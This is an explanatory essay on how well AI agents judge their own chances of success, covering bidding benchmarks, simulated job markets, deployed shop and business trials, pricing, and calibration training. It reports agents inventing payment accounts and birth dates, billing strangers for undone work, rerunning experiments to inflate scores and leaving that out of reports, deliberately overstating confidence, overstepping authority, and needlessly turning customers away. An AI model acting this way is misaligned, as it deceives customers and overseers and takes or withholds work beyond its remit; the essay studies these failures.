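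A model that accepts 60% of both kinds earns nothing, just like one that accepts them all. Suppose instead that a model estimates its chance of success at about 90% on tasks it can solve and about 75% on those it can't. If its threshold for accepting is 50%, it takes every contract and earns nothing. If it learns from failures to raise the threshold to 80%, it earns 50 cents per contract with the same estimates. The Sonnet models seem to have learned in a similar way, though much less perfectly, to use differences already present in their estimates.

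### Whether the choices were rational

Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions fitted their own stated chances of success. For each model and each amount it had won or lost so far, they looked for a stated chance above which it accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs accounted for nearly all the decisions. The models lost money mainly because they overestimated their chances, not because they ignored their own estimates.

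This test is fairly easy to pass because the researchers fitted the cut-offs to the decisions afterwards. If a model accepts almost everything, a low enough cut-off will always fit.

Someone who cares only about average profit would accept any contract with a chance of success above 50%. All the models had higher cut-offs, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. A cut-off of 70%, for example, implies that losing a dollar matters 2.33 times as much as gaining one (0.7 / 0.3). But a model that has just failed at two tasks it rated at 80% might decline the next such task because it now discounts its own estimates, and that would also be classed as risk aversion. The models were also told to decline any contract they were not confident about, which may have raised their cut-offs.

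In this design, a model learns whether it would have succeeded only if it accepts the contract. It can discover that it was overconfident by failing, but an agent that starts out too cautious would get little evidence of its mistake. The same is true of an agent that prices itself out of a real market.

The choice of tasks also limits what the experiment shows about self-knowledge. The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They left out the other 676 tasks in the benchmark, on which the models' results differed. A model could therefore choose well by recognising which tasks were hard for language models in general. It didn't need to know where its own abilities differed from another model's, which is what a buyer should be able to learn from a bid.

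### Forecasts from six models

Barkan and colleagues fixed the price of every contract. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, April 2026) tests whether models know enough to set a price. Two unrelated benchmarks are called *Market-Bench*, with a hyphen. Models run competing shops in one (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) and write programs that test trading strategies in the other (2025).

Fradkin and Krishnan used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. Six models read each task, then forecast their chance of fixing the bug in one attempt and how many tokens they would use. The researchers compared these forecasts with results from a strong scaffold, which let the models run commands, test their fixes and revise them.

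| Model | Success rate | Mean forecast | Brier skill | Thousands of tokens used | Thousands of tokens forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 92.9% | −0.11 | 56.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | 0.06 | 35.8 | 14.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 0.02 | 53.1 | 18.3 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −0.11 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −0.20 | 25.0 | 2.9 |
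| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −0.31 | 28.3 | 2.6 |

The models' success rates were within about 5 percentage points of each other, but their mean forecasts differed by more than 31 points. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each solved 75 of the 93 tasks, yet a buyer who believed their forecasts would have thought Gemini far better than GPT-5.2. Only the two Claude models forecast better than someone who always stated the model's average success rate, and only slightly. Gemini's Brier score was slightly worse than if it had forecast 93% for every task, so its forecasts must have done little to distinguish the tasks it would solve from those it would fail.

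Some of the GPT models' underconfidence may arise because the prompt did not describe the scaffold, although it gave the task and the commands for checking the result. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 74% in the strong scaffold and 48% in a much simpler one that Fradkin and Krishnan built. Its mean forecast of 63% fell between the two, so it was underconfident only relative to the strong scaffold.

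Not knowing the scaffold can't explain why GPT-5.2's token forecasts were so low, though. In the simpler scaffold, it used about 87,000 tokens per task, including second attempts, which is even further from its forecast of about 2,900.

The models underestimated their token use, with a typical forecast about a fifth of the actual number. The paper gives two figures for the median ratio of forecast to actual use, 0.02 in the main text and 0.19 in an appendix table. The larger figure must be the one for all six models, because only Gemini's ratio in the table above is close to 0.02. Fradkin and Krishnan confirm this in *Agent, Know Thyself!*, where they give a median of 0.2 overall and 0.02 for Gemini.

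### From forecasts to bids

Fradkin and Krishnan then turned each model's forecasts into break-even bids for their single-bidder auction, which has a $2 penalty and a random limit of up to $1 on what the buyer would pay. They drew 100 limits for every task. The table shows the results in cents per task offered. The last column is for a bidder that knows in advance which tasks it will solve and bids only on those.

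| Model | Auctions won | Profit the model expected | Profit reported | Profit with perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.2% | 7.7 | 8.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.3% | 6.2 | 6.4 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.6% | 35.3 | 30.3 | 39.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | 5.4 | 5.0 | 37.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 38.5 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 5.3% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 22.7 |

Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%, although both solved the same number of tasks. The gap is wide because the $2 penalty prices out any agent that puts its chance of success below about two thirds, and GPT-5.2's mean forecast was lower than that. The paper does not test other penalties or ranges for the buyer's limit, so the exact win rates are weak evidence about other markets.

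According to the table, Gemini also earned the most by far. This suggests that an agent profits from overrating itself, which counts against the argument that overconfidence is harmful. But the reported profit is too high to be correct if Gemini paid the penalty when it failed.

We can check this by assuming that Gemini bid about the same amount on every task. It would have won whenever the buyer's limit was above roughly 15 cents, so the limit averaged about 58 cents in the auctions it won. The buyer paid that amount for each success, so Gemini earned about 39 cents per task offered (0.846 × 0.806 × $0.58). It failed 19.4% of the tasks it won, so penalties should have cost it about 33 cents per task offered (0.846 × 0.194 × $2). That leaves about 6 cents before the cost of running the model, compared with the 30 cents reported.

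A likely explanation is a shortcut that works for expected profit but not for actual profit. A break-even bid already includes the expected penalty, so an agent's expected profit from winning is

p × (payment − bid),

where p is the chance of success it used to set the bid. If one replaces p with the actual result, 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, a failure seems to cost nothing. This calculation gives about 29 cents for Gemini, close to the reported figure.

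With the penalty included, overconfidence no longer looks profitable. If Gemini had forecast its true success rate of 80.6% on every task, it would have bid about 48 cents, won about half of its auctions and earned about 11 cents per task before running costs. Overconfidence therefore cost it nearly half its possible profit. GPT-5.2 lost even more through underconfidence. By the same method, it earned less than 2 cents per task, when forecasting its true success rate on every task would have earned it about 11 cents. Gemini may still have come first, but only because the other models won so few auctions.

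The comparison with perfect foresight overstates how much GPT-5.2 lost through poor self-assessment. GPT-5.2 earned nearly 38 cents less per task than it would have with perfect foresight, but repeated attempts at the same task often give different results, so part of that gap is luck that no agent could foresee. An agent that has an 80.6% chance of success on every task, and knows it, earns only about 11 cents per task because it can't tell which attempts will fail. An agent could earn more only if failures were predictable before the work starts.

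### Showing each model its own record

Fradkin and Krishnan next gave each model a short card showing its success rate on the other tasks, its average forecast and how many times more tokens it had used than it expected. When enough tasks came from the same software project, the card also showed separate figures for that project. For one fault in the mathematics library SymPy, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that the model had solved 81.5% of 92 other tasks, against an average forecast of 76.6%. On 21 SymPy tasks, it had solved 85.7%, against an average forecast of 68.0%. Fradkin and Krishnan asked the model to start from these figures and adjust for the task.

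| Average for the six models | Without the card | With the card |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Success rate | 79.0% | 79.0% |
| ECE | 0.107 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.184 | 0.169 |
| Brier skill | −0.107 | −0.022 |
| Tokens forecast as a share of tokens used | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Reported profit per task | 8.5 cents | 8.2 cents |

The card corrected most of the error in the average forecast. It did much less to help models tell which tasks they were more likely to succeed at. Their Brier skill was still slightly negative, so forecasting the average success rate for every task would have scored a little better. In the auction, Gemini won less often and the OpenAI models won more often, but reported profit hardly changed. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that a bidder's forecasts can be right on average and still be useless for allocating work.

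Their conclusion about allocation is sound, but the profit figures are weak evidence for it. If the figures leave out the penalty, they are most misleading for forecasts made without the card. When forecasts match the success rate, the penalties bidders allow for in their bids roughly equal the penalties they incur, so leaving the penalty out gives about the right profit. The 8.2 cents with the card may therefore be roughly correct, apart from underestimated running costs. Recalculated with the penalty, the average without the card falls to less than 3 cents, even before running costs. The card may well have raised bidders' profits considerably, just by raising overconfident bids and lowering underconfident ones.

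### A live market against a central router

In the simulation, the models never competed. Fradkin and Krishnan therefore also ran a live trial in which six models bid for 50 of the tasks. Each model asked for a payment and stated its chance of success, and the operator gave the task to the one with the highest score:

score = p × (value − payment asked) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

The winner had one chance to write a repair and could not run commands or see test results. If the repair failed, the operator offered the task to another model. No task got more than two attempts.

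To discourage overconfidence, the operator made the penalty larger for agents that stated a higher chance of success. This could not work well for choosing the winner, because the score multiplies the penalty by the agent's own stated chance of failure. If an agent asks for less than the task is worth and states a chance of success of at least 25%, stating a higher chance always raises its score, whatever the size of the penalty. The models also bore no real costs, since the operator paid for all the computing.

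| System | Tasks solved out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| Market with each model's past record | 28 |
| Central router | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, same scaffold | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 alone, strong scaffold | 37 |
| Best model for every task, strong scaffold | 42 |

The market solved 29 tasks and GPT-5.2 alone solved 24, a difference that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). Of the tasks that only one of them solved, the market solved 11 and GPT-5.2 solved 6. The market also had an advantage unrelated to bidding, because it could give a failed task to a different model, while GPT-5.2 alone could only retry it. The market used about a third more tokens in total, and about 10% more per solved task.

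Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether the bids helped by replacing them with a central router, GPT-5.2-pro, which read the tasks and information about the six models and then assigned the work. The models solved 27 tasks under the router and 23 in a new run of the market. The researchers attribute the market's lower score to Gemini, which bid aggressively and took tasks that other models would have done better. But Gemini bid under the same rules in the first run, so its overconfidence alone does not explain why the market did worse in the second.

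They then gave each model its past record before it bid, along with stricter instructions than those on the card. Each model had to start from its past success rate, subtract any past overconfidence, and raise the result only if the task was clearly easier than average. This market solved 28 tasks, one more than the router.

None of these differences is large enough to rank the systems. The same market solved 29 tasks in one run and 23 in another, so chance alone can produce a gap of six. The router's apparent lead was 8 percentage points, and detecting a true difference of that size would require about 600 tasks per system, if the runs are treated as independent. The router may also have had better information, since it had access to summaries of the models' reputations. The trial shows that the market had no advantage large enough to stand out from chance, but it does not show that a router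 is better than a market.

The benefit of having several different models is also uncertain, although Fradkin and Krishnan call it their most robust finding in their essay. The four systems with six models solved an average of about 27 tasks, compared with 24 for GPT-5.2. But one of the four systems solved only 23, and the researchers ran GPT-5.2 alone just once in the same scaffold.

The scaffold had a much larger effect than the method for choosing a model. GPT-5.2 solved 13 more tasks in the strong scaffold than in the simple one. With a third scaffold and twice as much time per task, it solved 35 tasks but used 321 million tokens, about 73 times as many as in the simple scaffold. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that a single price may be the wrong kind of bid, because an agent can often raise its chance of success by spending more. They suggest that agents instead state what they could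 achieve at several budgets.

Suppose the web-shop agent has a 50% chance of success if it spends $10 and 70% if it spends $20. At a fee of $40, the cheaper attempt earns $10 on average and the more expensive one $8. If the owner loses $200 for every day that customers can't log in, the owner would willingly pay extra for the $20 attempt. But to offer that choice, the agent would have to forecast its chance of success at each budget, and current models struggle to do this even for a single budget.

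Correcting the bids from outside is another option. *Agora* does this before its auction, reducing one model's ECE from 0.222 to 0.023.

### A simulated job market with reputations

An agent that works repeatedly in the same market can learn from its results, and so can its customers. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* tests this in a simulation called AI-Work, which resembles a website for freelance workers. In each of 100 rounds, an agent either bids for jobs or trains in one skill and earns nothing that round. The agents see one another's reputations and who won each job, but not their competitors' bids.

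Each agent has a hidden skill level between 0 and 1 for every type of job. It starts at 0.4, and each training session removes a tenth of the distance to 1, so ten sessions raise it to about 0.79. The quality of the agent's work is its skill level with a little random variation. Good work improves its public reputation, and so does training, because the simulation then publishes a test score. In the main experiments, clients choose mostly by the score

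reputation^0.6 × (bid / budget)^−0.4.

If an agent rated four stars out of five bids a client's full budget, an agent rated three stars has to bid about 65% of that budget to match its score.

To test which kinds of reasoning help an agent succeed, the researchers wrote three additions to a standard prompt. The first asked the agent to assess its own abilities, with questions such as "How good am I really at each skill?", and to consider whether its reputation was accurate. The second asked about competitors, and the third about long-term plans. Agents using the eight possible combinations, from none to all three, competed against each other in ten markets. An equal split would have given each combination 12.5% of the market.

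| Topic of the addition | Average market share without it | Average market share with it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own abilities | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Competitors and clients | 11.0% | 14.0% |
| Long-term plans | 11.1% | 13.9% |

Self-assessment had the largest effect. Agents with all three additions got 18% of the market, compared with 7.5% for those with none. The researchers report that all three effects are highly significant, but they counted each ten-round period as a separate observation. An agent's reputation carries over from one period to the next, so the evidence is weaker than the significance test suggests.

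In 25 larger markets, where all the language-model agents ran on GPT-5, agents with the full prompt had an average share of 14.3%. The two groups with standard prompts averaged 9.7% and 9.3%. According to the abstract of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* on the conference website, successful agents also had better reputations. In these markets, however, agents with the full prompt won more jobs despite averaging 2.83 stars, compared with 2.97 for agents with one of the standard prompts.

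The original prompt's length alone does not explain its benefit. A longer prompt might help simply by making an agent think more, so the researchers also tested prompts of similar length on other subjects. Agents with the original prompt got 6.1% of the market, compared with 3.6% for those with a standard prompt. Agents with prompts about other market topics, such as risk and timing, averaged 4.2%, and those with prompts on general topics, such as clear communication, averaged 2.8%.

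In another comparison, the researchers gave some agents only the three headings, with a brief instruction under each, and others only the market advice. Agents with the headings got 6.2%, those with the advice 5.0%, those with both 7.9%, and those with a standard prompt 4.3%. Even a brief reminder to consider one's own position seems to have helped, although this comparison does not separate its effect from that of the reminders about competitors and planning.

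These results show that agents can benefit from thinking about their abilities. They do not show that the agents judged themselves accurately, because the experiment never compares an agent's opinion of its skill with the hidden number. The self-assessment questions also asked whether the agent should train more, so the benefit may have come partly from better investment decisions.

The skill in the main experiments is also only a number in the simulation. GPT-5 may be excellent at programming, but its agent starts with a skill of 0.4 and can learn about that skill only from test scores, reputation and results. The agent interprets a largely public record, much as an outside analyst would. Its task is more like reading the card in *MarketBench* than judging whether it can repair a particular fault.

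Market share is also relative, so if every agent used the better prompt, their average share could not rise. A client benefits only if the work goes to better agents or agents become more skilled, and the comparison of prompts measures neither.

### How payment rules change the value of self-knowledge

In the main version of AI-Work, an agent that wins a job receives the full price however badly it does the work. It can therefore prosper by bidding low, even though poor work harms its reputation. In a comparison of eight models, GPT-OSS-120B had the largest market share, 15.0%, and its winning bids averaged only 55% of the client's budget.

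When the researchers paid agents in proportion to the quality of their work, the average benefit to clients rose from 0.31 to 0.66 on the simulation's scale, and it rose in every version of the market they tried. Agents also trained more on average, but not in every version. Paying for quality gives an agent a reason to consider how well it will do a job, whereas a fixed fee mainly encourages it to consider whether it will get the job.

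An agent may also overstate its confidence on purpose. *MarketBench* and the contract experiment treat a model's stated chance of success as its honest estimate. *The Confidence Game* (2026) studies agents that benefit when a user delegates a task to them and can exaggerate their confidence. In a simplified version without real tasks, a language-model agent reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks for which its true confidence was low. In situations where a perfectly strategic agent would always exaggerate, it did so about 72% of the time. It held back partly because it overestimated how much trust it would lose after a single failure.

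A payment rule like the one Porter and colleagues designed can discourage bluffing, but not honest overconfidence. Better self-assessment would reduce that overconfidence, but it would also help a bluffer judge when an exaggerated claim is likely to succeed.

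## Evidence from deployed agents and real sales of agent work

In the experiments with contracts and auctions, nobody lost real money and no customer complained. Agents that run shops or sell services deal with people who haggle, lie, change their minds and ask for refunds. Field cases can therefore reveal failures that a set of software repair tasks can't, such as promising an early delivery date to please a customer.

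Real deployments provide only weak measurements of how well agents know their own abilities. Operators rarely ask an agent for its chance of success before it accepts a job, so there is usually no forecast to compare with the result. Most jobs happen only once, so the agent's true success rate is unknown, and nobody learns how it would have done on the jobs it declined. To isolate the cost of poor self-assessment, an operator would have to record a forecast for every job, make the agent attempt a random share of the jobs it wanted to decline, and compare its earnings with those of agents given better forecasts. Anthropic's office shop, the fifteen businesses set up by the AI testing company Andon Labs, and the research institute Epoch AI's tests of agents as researchers each lacked at least one of these steps, so none of them isolates that cost.

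A broken promise can also have several causes. Suppose an agent promises to repair the web shop by Friday and delivers nothing. It may have overestimated its ability, or it may have known the work was unfinished and said it was finished. Its instructions may have required it to accept every request, or its scaffold may have lacked a tool for running the program. Only overestimating its ability is clearly an error of self-assessment, although an agent that knew its limits would also take a missing tool into account.

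### A shop that quoted prices without checking

Anthropic's *Project Vend* put an agent nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025, and the shop lost money. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, chose the stock, set prices and answered employees' messages, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

One of Claudius's mistakes resembles a bad bid. When employees began asking for cubes of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, it quoted prices without research and sold cubes for less than they had cost. It also gave over-optimistic delivery times. These errors don't show how well Claudius could estimate cost and time, because it had a search tool and didn't use it before answering.

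Other failures are harder to class as misjudged ability. For a time, Claudius told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. No software agent can do that, but Claudius was claiming to be human at the time, and Anthropic does not know what triggered this. Employees also persuaded it to give discounts and free items, which Anthropic attributes partly to Claudius's training as a helpful assistant. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

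A second report on Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in December 2025, covers a longer trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic now made Claudius use its research tools to check prices and delivery times before replying to a request for a new product. Its prices became higher and its delivery times longer, but both were more realistic. A new inventory system always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Weeks with losses largely disappeared.

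Anthropic counts the required checks among the changes that helped most. It is unclear how much they helped, because the models, tools and instructions also changed, and employees had begun to tire of pushing for discounts. But the result suggests that some of the bad promises in the first trial came from answering too quickly, which an operator can prevent without improving the model's self-knowledge.

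Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its blind spots.

Claudius and Cash also made promises they had no authority to make. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that US law has banned such contracts since 1958. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, though it had no permission to hire anyone and the wage was below California's minimum. A perfect forecast of their own skill would not have prevented either mistake. It also would not have stopped the *Wall Street Journal* reporters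 who, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock.

These results may not hold for current models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They estimate that 44% of the effects have largely disappeared and another 34% have weakened. One of the effects that has largely disappeared is models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged, which is much like Claudius's readiness to give discounts.

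### Businesses that sold to the public

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models of late 2026 each started five online businesses, and all 15 lost money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. The agents had to deliver within 24 hours, make refunds easy and sell something a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

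| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did the least. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and asked for human help 21 times. It also read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers, including a Santa actor who was available in time. It seems to have lost these sales because of how it read its instructions, not because it underestimated its skill, though an underconfident bidder could lose sales in the same way. *Homo Agenticus* lists being rule-abiding to the point of passivity among the ways agents differ from people.

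Gemini 4 Neon promised customers things it did not yet have. It may have overestimated what it could obtain in time, or it may have said whatever would close a sale. The second explanation is somewhat more plausible because Neon also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. We can't estimate the losses from any overconfidence without a count of the promises Neon failed to keep.

Claude Fable 5.2 lost money mainly on advertising. Its funeral-programme business took in $338 from two customers but lost $503. Its business preparing energy-code reports for builders took in $316 from four customers and lost $134. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly as much as the $1,710 its five businesses spent. Fable therefore seems to have misjudged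 how many people would buy, rather than whether it could do the work.

These losses leave out the cost of computing, which may have been larger than all the other costs. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each started with $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they used about $2,800 of computing, or $400 each, spent about $360 on everything else, and earned nothing. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had not done. The researchers voided the invoices at once. An instruction that mentioned only money may have encouraged this false billing, which is not evidence that the agent misjudged its abilities.

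Weak memory can also look like poor judgement. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm in April 2026. The agent in charge ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, but on some days it ordered bread too late for the staff to make sandwiches. An Andon Labs employee suspected that the agent forgot what it had bought because old orders had dropped out of its context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. If so, a reliable stock list would have prevented much of the waste.

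### Reports of finished work

A customer who buys research or software often has to rely on the agent's report of what it did, whereas a shop's losses show up in its bank account. *Homo Agenticus* warns that agents can be confident they have done something without checking. In laboratory tests, models often rated failed software repairs highly. In some field cases, an agent's report was more favorable than what it had written while working.

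*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether agents can invent a new way to train language models. Epoch AI judged the agents' methods against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

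Fable's method brought no real improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower. In a similar amount of training time, it achieved only 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

When they struggled to make progress, both agents repeated almost identical training runs. The best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is, as with the winner's curse, so luck could make a useless method look good. Both agents' working notes show they recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

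Better self-knowledge would not have fixed these reports, because the agents had already recognised the problem and left most of it out. Owen and Bye remain unsure whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. The task may have contributed, since it asked for a method that beat a strong existing one, and an honest report would have had to admit failure. In Sol's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, OpenAI acknowledges more broadly that the model sometimes cheats (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

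Epoch AI also tried newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, but its report did not mention where the idea came from. A customer paying for an original invention would have needed an expert to discover that the idea was borrowed.

An honest agent can still file a false report if it does not recognise its own mistakes. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. In one small experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Nothing suggests that Astra knew its token limit had caused them. An agent that mistakes its own error for a finding will also overestimate the chance that its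 work is correct.

The best two models in that study, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met on average 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees' work. The researchers would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees.

Flawed reports seem to be common in research by agents. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that the researchers examined 135 papers written by AI, and that only three of the nine agents produced a paper that passed the integrity review. This measures how far a buyer can trust finished work, but does not show how many of the flaws came from agents that believed their own claims.

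### Whether customers notice a weaker agent

If customers could tell good agents from bad ones by their results, a market would depend less on what agents report about themselves. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), which had a randomly chosen comparison group, provides evidence on this. In December 2025, Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, each with $100 to spend, and closed deals without asking anyone's approval. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

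Anthropic ran three more markets in parallel as simulations. In two of them, each employee's agent was equally likely to run on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Opus agents made about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. On average, they also sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying, which are large differences given the median price of $12. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

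The employees did not seem to notice the difference. On a scale where 4 means fair to both sides, they rated the Opus agents' deals 4.05 on average and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had an Opus agent in one mixed market and a Haiku agent in the other, 17 preferred the Opus agent's results and 11 preferred the Haiku agent's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

The agents traded goods, not their own work, and the experiment did not test whether they knew how well they negotiated. It does show that customers' ratings can fail to reflect real differences in ability, which weakens the case for using reputation in place of self-assessment. Someone who sold a bicycle for $38 never learns that they could have got $65. Ratings should work better when failure is obvious. The web-shop owner, for example, will soon learn that customers still can't log in.

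### Who pays when the estimate is wrong

How a seller charges for work determines who pays for a wrong estimate. Model providers charge by the token whether or not the work succeeds, so the seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' trial ran up a computing bill without earning anything. Customers of Andon Labs' businesses paid for a product and were entitled to an easy refund, so the seller bore the risk of failure.

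Suppose an attempt at the web-shop repair costs $10 and succeeds half the time, but the agent estimates an 80% chance of success. The seller trusts this estimate and sets a price meant to break even. The table compares payment for usage, payment only on success, and payment only on success with a guarantee that pays the customer $20 if the repair fails.

| Terms | Price | Average payment from customer per job | Seller's average profit per job |
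|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | $10 per attempt | $10 | $0 |
| Success only | $12.50 per success | $6.25 | −$3.75 |
| Success, with guarantee | $17.50 per success | −$1.25 | −$11.25 |

When the customer pays for usage, the agent's overconfidence costs the seller nothing, but the customer pays $20 for each working repair instead of the $12.50 it expected. When the customer pays only for successful repairs, the seller bears the loss, and the guarantee triples it. With the guarantee, the customer receives more in compensation than it pays in fees, though half its repairs still fail.

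A refund has the same effect as payment on success, except that the customer has to notice the failure and ask for the money back. If half the jobs succeed and the customer notices 60% of the failures, the seller keeps its fee on 70% of jobs. With a fee of $12.50 per job, the seller's loss falls to $1.25 per job and the customer pays $17.50 for each working repair. Payment by outcome therefore protects a customer only to the extent that someone checks the outcome, and it rewards an agent for hiding its failures. *Homo Agenticus* recommends inspection and escrow, where a third party holds the payment until the buyer has what was promised.

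The seller can also ignore the agent's 80% and rely on its own records. If they show that half of such repairs succeed, the break-even price is $20 for payment on success and $40 with the guarantee. Anthropic took a partial step in this direction when it made Claudius look up costs and delivery times before making an offer. Epoch AI also judged by results, and now partly automates basic charts because Claude Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable one on the first try most of the time. Reliable records are easy to collect for basic charts, which are routine and quick for a person to check, but much harder to collect for a log-in fault that the seller has never seen before.

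## Attempts to correct self-assessment, by training and from outside

A seller with no records of a new kind of fault can try to improve the agent's own judgement. Changing the prompt has helped only partly. The record card in MarketBench corrected models' average forecasts but hardly helped them predict which tasks they would complete. Telling reviewers to look for bugs lowered one model's estimates for both good and bad repairs. Developers can also train the model, but they need a reward that is highest when the stated confidence is accurate.

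### A reward for accurate confidence

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward ignores confidence, so a guess stated with certainty earns as much as one stated with doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a Brier penalty from it. If the model states confidence c, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

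reward = y − (c − y)².

A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − c)²] − (1 − p) × c² = p² − (c − p)².

As with the Brier score itself, the model does best by stating its true chance of being right (c = p). Its average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

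Not every proper scoring rule has this second property. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. The logarithmic score has the same problem, even when combined with the reward for correctness. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

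Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The last column of the table averages six tests on other material.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
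| Same, with a second model judging the answers | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time, since its accuracy and calibration error add up to 100%. The new reward corrected this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy. The model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones improved less. Its Brier score was 0.21, against about 0.235 for always stating its accuracy as its confidence, so its Brier skill was only about 0.1. On maths, a second model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. Calibration also got much worse on unfamiliar material.

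The model stated its confidence after working out an answer, so this training helps an agent more in deciding what to deliver than in deciding which jobs to accept. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. For one patient, the model gave tuberculosis a 40% chance, and pneumonia and bronchitis 30% each. A similar reward might train an agent to state its chance of success at several budgets.

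### Training a model to decline

A developer can also reward a model for declining a task. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and an amount u in between for falling back on a safe option, such as answering "I don't know". The model then earns more on average by attempting a task only if its chance of success is above u.

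This reward is correct in principle but hard to train with. In a maze where reaching a safe square earned 0.4, two common training methods soon produced a program that went to the safe square every time. Once a program almost always declines, it makes too few attempts to learn that some would succeed. Arora and colleagues therefore maximised

(1 − u) × log(chance of success) + u × log(1 − chance of error).

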